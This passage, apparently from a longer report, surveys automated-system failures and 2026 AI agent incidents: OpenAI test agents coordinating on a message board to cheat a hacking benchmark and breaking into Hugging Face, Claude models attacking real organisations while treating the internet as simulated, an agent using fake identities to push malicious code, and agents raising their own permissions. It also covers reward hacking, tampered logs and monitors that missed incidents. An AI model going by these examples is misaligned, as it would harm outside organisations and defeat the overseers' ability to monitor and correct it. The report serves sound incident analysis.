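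Grigorev went further and stopped letting agents run commands at all. Claude can still draft a Terraform plan, but he reviews it and runs it himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and a program restores one every night to check that it works. This is much safer, but he now has to do some of the work he had delegated to the agent.

Newer models have not eliminated the problem. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov's Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Months of work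 were lost, and the show could not air.

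## AI agents that attacked outside companies during tests, 2026

The coding agents that deleted databases used access that people had given them or left within reach. In July 2026, during testing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hundreds of AI agents went further and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until about a week later. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and a British government institute had reported attacks by agents in their own tests.

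Most of these agents were being tested for hacking ability. Developers run such tests before releasing a model, to learn what safeguards it needs. The agent has to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of secret text, called a flag, as proof. Testers turn off the filters that stop customers from using the model to hack, to see what the model itself can do. That usually leaves one main protection, the sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it.

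### The attack on Hugging Face

Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents the company's own findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

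On 7 July, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The company intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board.
2. Over the next two days, the agents divided up the work of cheating on the test. One acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others reached the internet, where one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had exposed.
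3. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to join in.
4. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They got past technical barriers at both companies and altered some records of their own actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and saw a limited amount of other internal data.

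About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the message board, but of the 533 that were using it during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. This suggests that contact with other agents made agents much more likely to join, although an agent already looking for a way to cheat was also more likely to find the board.

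### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI attributes the attack partly to misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. It specifically blames reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known example from about a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

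Training can make reward hacking worse. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat. OpenAI found that this had happened to the research model. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the test computer and changed the time there. This kind of probing became more common as a training run went on.

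OpenAI worked this out from past records, which cannot prove that the training caused the attack. Anthropic came closer to proof with an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. Real training contains a smaller share of flawed exercises, but when Anthropic checked its own exercises in the spring of 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of them.

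The agents also had no good way to give up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken into in the intended way. If they are right, models had already found answers to some of these tasks by other routes, because only 198 tasks were unsolved.

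An agent with an impossible task could have stopped and reported the problem, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. The agents also understood the rules. According to Wijk and colleagues, their instructions clearly allowed only the intended method, though OpenAI has not published those instructions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

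OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. Agents helped each other even when they gained nothing from it, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. They also adopted each other's goals. One agent held back from attacking Hugging Face because it reasoned that the instructions did not cover real outside systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

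A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, because the message would have gone to a real person through a system the agents had broken into. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of those reasoned that it was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Even if few agents had used a simple channel for reporting problems, one report might have been enough.

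### Answers, or a way to fool the scorer

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

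The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified the main motive as information about the scorer for about 60% of them, and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Most agents had several motives, with 97 showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

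The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, because OpenAI's shorter account also describes agents that attacked Hugging Face to satisfy the scorer when they already had the flag. It still affects the choice of remedy, since keeping answers off the internet would stop an agent from copying them but not from trying to deceive whatever checks its work.

The reports also describe the altered records differently. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two reports may be referring to different logs. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, with little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because people who investigate incidents depend on the same kinds of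 records.

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, but OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the training in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues explain in their footnotes that OpenAI allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the version they wrote for the company. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

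Another weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, because nobody could read so many long records in six days. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes during the analysis but did not catch it lying, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

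The agents had been using an earlier message board since May. On 12 May, during training, one of them needed a file that was missing from its task and left a note for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was developing.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
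| 27 June | An alert that led to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | An outage in an internal service, caused by the agents, who had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known weakness and resumed testing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that an intruder had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
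| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity, then stolen credentials that pointed to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

Unlike the engineers at Knight Capital, OpenAI's staff had weeks to act and could have stopped the tests at any point. One team knew about the message board in May and responders knew in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not know it existed or did not understand its importance. Their fix to the service wiped the board, but the research model had trained while the board was in use, and its agents built a new one the day after testing resumed.

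OpenAI also had AI monitors that would probably have helped. They read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a mediocre monitor might have caught them.

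Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several systems, so 30 minutes would have been fast enough. Making a pause the default is probably more important than the deadline, because on 27 June staff looked at an alert, found its cause and let the test continue.

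Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Claude and the "simulated" internet

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour by its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, the models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The company later found a fourth incident in a batch of records that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

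In all four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test environment, which an outside firm had built, was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of it.

| Model | What it did | What its reasoning made of the target | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | Tried to quit earlier, but could not |
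| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs and took data | Real, but part of the exercise | No |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated | No |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Simulated at first, then real | Yes, once it recognised that the target was real |

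The Opus 4.6 case is the clearest example of a test that left the model no way to quit. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model accidentally disabled its own practice target, which made the task impossible. It repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. It then broke into a real system and continued until it had used up its computing budget. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others because the model tried to quit.

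It is most worried about Mythos 5, which uploaded its malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. Early on, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers it could see gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which the model took as proof that somebody had staged them.

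In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that view in a later reassessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Anthropic changed its view partly because of a test like the one missing from the PocketOS case. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently.

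Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the edits made the simulation less believable, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the run's history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic also found that the model was reckless, meaning it was willing to risk harm to finish the task.

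Opus 4.7 responded better to the edits, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model did worse than it had first appeared to. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from its most recent model stopping by itself, but in most of the reruns that model kept attacking.

The false instruction that nothing was real is partly to blame, since a person told the same thing might also be slow to change their mind. But it hardly explains why Mythos 5 kept going as evidence grew that it was not in a simulation.

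The Mythos 5 incident also shows that an AI monitor is not an independent check if it accepts the model's version of events. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards, and found that they would have missed the incident because they also concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's agents were easier to catch because many of them wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour.

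### A test on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

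| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

These percentages are far higher than Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 runs, but many of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet. The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used these messages, so OpenAI's practice of training models to cooperate cannot be the only reason agents work together.

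In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer had effective control because they had time to read the code and the authority to reject it.

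AISI's own controls worked more slowly. The behaviour began on 25 July, and security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had not built real-time monitoring for the exercise. In some runs, its instructions also led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no permitted solution. This probably encouraged the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because agents did the same in some runs where they could have solved the challenge by permitted means.

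Other cases did not involve hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic attributes most of its recent incidents to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip looks more like misspecification, since a model that practises on live websites will eventually send something to a real person.

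### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is a real improvement, but 30% is still a high rate for attacks on an outsider. The newer models' rate is also hard to interpret, because they caused harm only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, though more alignment training seems to reduce it.

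OpenAI reports that agents can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the same instructions and software as its customers' versions. The risk of an incident may fall by much less, because one agent's discovery can spread to all the others. If 20,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, about 20 of them will. If each agent's chance is 100 times smaller, the probability that at least one starts an attack is still about 18%.

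Both companies have also changed how they run tests. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic wants testers to confirm that every task has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the statement "You do not have internet access" is false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies. These changes take little effort, and phrasing limits as instructions would have removed the excuse that the Claude models used.

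### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Press reports often called OpenAI's agents "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to both that word and "misaligned" in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, an article in Tech Policy Press. They argue that OpenAI's managers set the goals, chose the safeguards and decided to resume testing after the July outage. They warn that investigators who start by asking why the model behaved as it did may end up supplying the company's defence. Nguyen and colleagues would rather treat the incident as an ordinary safeguard failure, for which the law can hold a company responsible.

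The record of missed warnings supports much of this. The warnings were enough to show that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, without any new theory of machine behaviour. OpenAI also kept one important form of control, since it could shut the agents down once it decided to. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first warning and the final shutdown. This slightly overstates the delay, because OpenAI began stopping the tests after 54 days and spent the other ten shutting down remaining copies of the model.

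It goes too far to treat the model's behaviour as a distraction. People designed the training, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and investigators cannot tell which training decisions were at fault without studying what the model learned from them. Attributing an incident to misalignment also does not always serve a company's interests. Anthropic's first account mainly blamed a misconfigured test, which was more flattering to the company than misalignment. Anthropic had to examine Claude's reasoning to find out that this account was wrong.

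Several authorities are investigating OpenAI, including a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The law is unsettled. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If the cases depend on what OpenAI knew, what its staff saw in May and June may matter more than anything the agents wrote.

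## What the cases share and where they differ

It makes sense to sort failures by the change that would have prevented them. A better way of classifying radar tracks might have saved the Tornado over Kuwait, but it would not stop an AI agent from using a stolen password.

In some cases, the system misjudged its surroundings. Patriot's computer mistook an aircraft for a missile, Uber's software repeatedly lost track of a pedestrian's path, and Cruise's software recorded a side impact when a woman was under the car. In cases of misspecification, the instructions were at fault. Uber programmed its software to delay braking for a second after recognising an emergency, and the fund in the flash crash set its program to sell regardless of price.

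Other failures came from the interaction of two elements. Knight Capital's leftover code was harmless until new code reused its flag. At Überlingen, two instructions conflicted, though either would have worked alone. In the newest kind of failure, the machine pursues a goal by means it can identify as forbidden by its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did.

Two more mechanisms, a shared fault and a supervisor without effective control, explain how a failure grew but not how it began.

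Most of the cases involved several mechanisms, and choosing the main ones takes some judgement. In the table, the people who "could have stopped it" are those who had some means of doing so, whether or not they deserve blame.

| Case | Main mechanisms | Time to intervene | Who could have stopped it | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Misreading; crew without a wider picture | A minute at most | The crew, by waiting | No, two deaths |
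| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Probably interaction between radars; director unaware of automatic mode | Seconds | The director | No, one death |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Interaction between trading programs | Minutes, then seconds | The exchange, which paused trading automatically | Mostly, since prices recovered and exchanges cancelled many trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Interaction between old and new code; staff without information | 45 minutes | Staff, by disconnecting the program | No, the firm lost over $460 million |
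| Uber's test car, 2018 | Misreading; misspecified braking delay | Two to four seconds | The operator | No, one death |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Misreading from one sensor; shared fault; pilots without information | Minutes in the air, months between the crashes | The pilots, Boeing or the FAA | No, 346 deaths |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Interaction between a controller and a machine | About half a minute | The Tupolev's crew, by following the machine | No, 71 deaths |
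| Cruise taxi, 2023 | Misreading | Under two seconds before the car moved again | Nobody | No, further injury |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Interaction between two features; shared fault | Eight weeks until the fix | Waymo | No known injuries |
| Replit, 2025 | Agent ignored an instruction | Unknown | Replit, by enforcing the freeze | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Agent swapped a file; owner without information | As long as the owner wanted | The owner | Yes, after a day |
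| PocketOS, 2026 | Forbidden means | Nine seconds | The owner or the cloud provider, in advance | Yes, after two days |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Forbidden means; agents influencing one another | Weeks | OpenAI's staff | Partly, since the agents had copied private code |

More time helped less than one might expect. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and OpenAI's had weeks, but both groups misunderstood what they were seeing. People's ability to undo the harm depended mainly on what the machine could reach. An operator may be able to restore a database from a backup, even if the mistake that damaged it was as foolish as one that crashes an aircraft.

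### What recurs

In many of these cases, people relied on a safeguard that nobody had tested in the conditions that mattered. Boeing never tested its four-second assumption with all the alarms sounding at once. Knight's compliance review did not cover a malfunction in SMARS, and PocketOS lost its recent backups along with the volume they were meant to protect. Testing a safeguard can take fairly little effort, as the nightly trial restore at DataTalks.Club shows.

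Early warnings were also common. Army tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, and a Boeing engineer asked about a single-sensor failure almost three years before the first crash. OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board in May. But investigators who search a company's files after an accident will often find a worried e-mail. Nobody searches the files of companies that had no accident, so it is hard to know how well such e-mails predict disaster. Warnings are most persuasive when the same thing has already happened, as on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and in the earlier deletion at Railway.

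Several systems also had more authority than their task required. A token that PocketOS created to manage web domains could delete the company's records. MCAS could push the nose down any number of times, and Knight's program could trade far beyond its account's limit.

The Tempe crash is an exception, because the software had too little authority to brake. Limiting a machine's power is good advice only if the machine keeps the power it needs to prevent harm.

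### Working around a limit

MCAS and Knight's program kept repeating the same actions, and a working limit would probably have stopped either one. Some AI agents found ways around working limits, which none of the older machines tried to do.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects examples from ordinary use for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in a read-only mode, noted in its reasoning that it could not write files. It then raised its own permissions and wrote one. Google's Gemini, restricted to making plans, reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change code. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to keep posting.

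These examples come from users' posts, so some could be fake or missing important context. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its behaviour. But OpenAI, Anthropic and outside investigators had much fuller records of the July 2026 attacks, and those records also show agents noting a limit and going past it.

A partial safeguard gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying than against an accidental error. Suppose there are 100 ways to carry out a forbidden action and a company blocks 99 of them. An error that hits one at random will get through one time in 100, but an agent that keeps trying different ways will eventually find the open one.

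Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, connects this tendency to the unexpected shortcuts that machine-learning systems have long found, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The boat-racing agent's shortcut affected only a score, but an agent with tools and internet access can take a shortcut that involves somebody else's computer, even without a hostile aim.

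### 445 dives by an underwater robot

Famous accidents are a biased sample because people study them for being deadly, expensive or strange. A more representative sample would also include periods when nothing went wrong.

*What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) draws on the records of Sentry, a robot that explores the deep sea for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts. For each dive, Sentry's operators write a short account of what they planned and what happened. A dive typically lasts 12 to 24 hours. The study covers 445 dives, with about 5,400 hours of operation and more than 12,000 kilometres of travel.

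Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, read the accounts and sorted each problem by cause (hardware, software, environment or human error) and by effect (ending the mission, making the robot depart from its plan, or only wearing it down). The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
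| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

Sentry's failure rate is therefore either 43% or 5%, depending on whether one counts every departure from the plan or only the missions it did not complete. On some dives, Sentry ran into trouble but still did its job, and GPT-4o labelled these as failures while Claude considered them successes. On one of these dives, a methane sensor attached to Sentry created so much drag that the robot strayed from its survey lines at higher speeds. It still surveyed every planned altitude, and the operators decided to go slower on later dives.

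Hardware was the most common cause of trouble, but no cause accounted for a majority. Thierauf and Scheutz do not publish each cause's share, so a closer comparison with other machines is impossible. Broken hardware plays a smaller part in the famous cases, though examples include the damaged sensor on the Ethiopian airliner and the faulty identification equipment on the Tornado. Engineers expect parts to break and prepare for it, which may be why few of these failures become famous.

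Most of Sentry's problems did not end the mission, and the robot or its operators often resolved them safely. A list of famous accidents would leave out almost all such recoveries. But Sentry is a single robot with a professional crew, so its 5% figure is weak evidence of how often self-driving taxis or coding agents fail.

### Counting incidents with AI agents

No comparable logbook exists for AI agents, so researchers have to look for incidents in public sources. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. They found about 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Another scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.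 Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

Scheming here means the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned also counts. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, meaning that the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about the source. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer after he rejected it.

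Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. The more serious incidents are harder to interpret, because an incompetent agent and a scheming one may both delete a database. The examples of harm apparently include the DataTalks.Club deletion, which was not covert because Claude announced the command in advance.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 (4.9-fold). Over the same period, posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold, and complaints about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably conclude that more talk about AI does not fully explain the increase. But several new agents came out during those months, and the comparison does not adjust for how many more people were using them.

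The centre had counted more than 1,600 incidents by late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The centre recorded more than 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June. If its method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen well below its February and March level before rising again.

### What the AI Incident Database can show

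The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents and incidents. There was no such requirement for AI when the archive began, so the archive relied on events that the press or researchers had covered, according to its *Initial Collection Methodology*.

The AI Incident Database is good evidence that a kind of failure has been alleged and a good place to find the original reports, but it is much weaker evidence of how common that failure is. Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it probably over-represents rich countries, well-known companies and events reported in English. It also omits many successes. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, editors count a near harm, but they usually do not if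 the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

The editors' interests also affect the numbers. The archive added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including 18 with robots, vehicles and other physical systems and 11 with agents or cybersecurity. It also gained a cluster of cases from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports about fake election videos there prompted him to search for earlier ones. The cluster is therefore weak evidence of whether Kosovo has more such incidents than its neighbours.

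Sources also count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. The OECD's monitor includes hazards and draws on news coverage differently, so its total of about 17,600 is roughly ten times the database's. Neither total covers what companies keep private. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

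The archive's labels give a rough idea of which mechanisms are common. In the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, a classification of technical causes, the most common known cause is generalisation failure (68 incidents), in which a system does badly in situations unlike those it learned from. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the same archive, puts the overwhelming majority of safety failures under lack of capability or robustness. Most reported failures therefore seem closer to Cruise's misreading than to the attack on Hugging Face. This conclusion is tentative because news reports often lack the technical detail needed to identify a cause.

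### Why a count is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. A public count is missing the number of uses, and it also misses the failures that nobody reports:

reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

The 4.9-fold rise could have come from any of the three terms. If use, the failure rate and the share of failures reported each grew 1.7-fold, the count would grow 4.9-fold (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7). If use grew sixfold and reporting habits stayed the same, the failure rate must have fallen by about 18%. Public data are not enough to tell these possibilities apart, but the companies that run the models could narrow them down by publishing how many tasks their agents complete.

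The share of failures due to each cause does not show how often each kind of failure happens. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of tests for robots, includes an analysis of 4,772 failures. In three groups of tests, between 28% and 38% of the failures had a cognitive cause, compared with under 8% in ten other groups. A robot could have a high share of cognitive failures simply because it rarely fails in any other way.

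Sentry's records and Waymo's mileage are more informative because they include uneventful use. Sentry aborted about once in every 225 hours of operation, a rate a competitor could try to beat. No equivalent figure exists for how often a coding agent deletes a live database.

### The five assumptions revisited

The case for delegation rested on five assumptions, and the failures broke all of them.

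| Assumption | Cases that break it |
|---|---|
| The machine has the right aim | OpenAI's agents, which pursued a passing result by attacking an outside company; Replit's agent, which ignored the freeze |
| It reads the world soundly | Patriot, Uber, Cruise and the 737 MAX; Mythos 5, which treated the real internet as a simulation |
| Its errors do not repeat across copies | Waymo's cars near school buses; the 737 MAX; OpenAI's agents, which spread their methods to one another |
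| There is time to intervene | Patriot, Cruise and PocketOS; Knight, whose staff could not find the fault before the losses were ruinous |
| The harm can be undone | Every case with a death or serious injury; the private code that OpenAI's agents copied |

The Tempe crash only partly breaks the fourth assumption, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake.

The assumptions do hold well enough in some settings for delegation to be worthwhile. Auto GCAS and Waymo's driving on ordinary city streets are the clearest examples.

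Breaking one assumption does not always lead to disaster. Waymo's cars and the 737 MAX each had a fault shared across the fleet, but the one in Waymo's cars caused no known collision, partly because of luck. The coding agents failed in their aim or their judgement, but copies of the data limited the harm.

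## Whether failure is inherent in autonomy

With hindsight, a different sensor, limit or rule would have prevented almost every failure in these cases. But some theorists argue that accidents are inherent in certain systems, so fixing one cause leaves others to be discovered. "Inherent" can mean that failure is always possible, that it is certain given enough use, or that serious failure is likely enough to matter. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others.

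A machine with discretion can always fail, almost by definition, because if it can choose between actions, it can choose the wrong one. The only exception is when every available action is acceptable in every situation, and then the choice hardly matters. But people can also choose wrongly. A human driver may pull out at the wrong moment, so the possibility of failure alone is no reason to prefer the human.

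Failure becomes certain only if the risk persists. If a system has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 years and more than 99% after 500. But if its owners learn from small failures and halve the risk each year, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 2%. The system will then probably never have a serious accident, although one remains possible in any year.

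Even if failure is certain in the long run, that may not matter in practice. A machine with a constant one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year would eventually have one if it ran forever, but if its owners scrap it after 30 years, the chance is only 0.003%.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that some systems will have accidents however many warnings and safeguards engineers add. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between one event and the next, which is why the flash crash was so hard to interrupt. A nuclear power plant meets both conditions. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple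 ways, while a university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely spreads to another within seconds.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Scharre retells what happened.

1. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this.
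3. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open.
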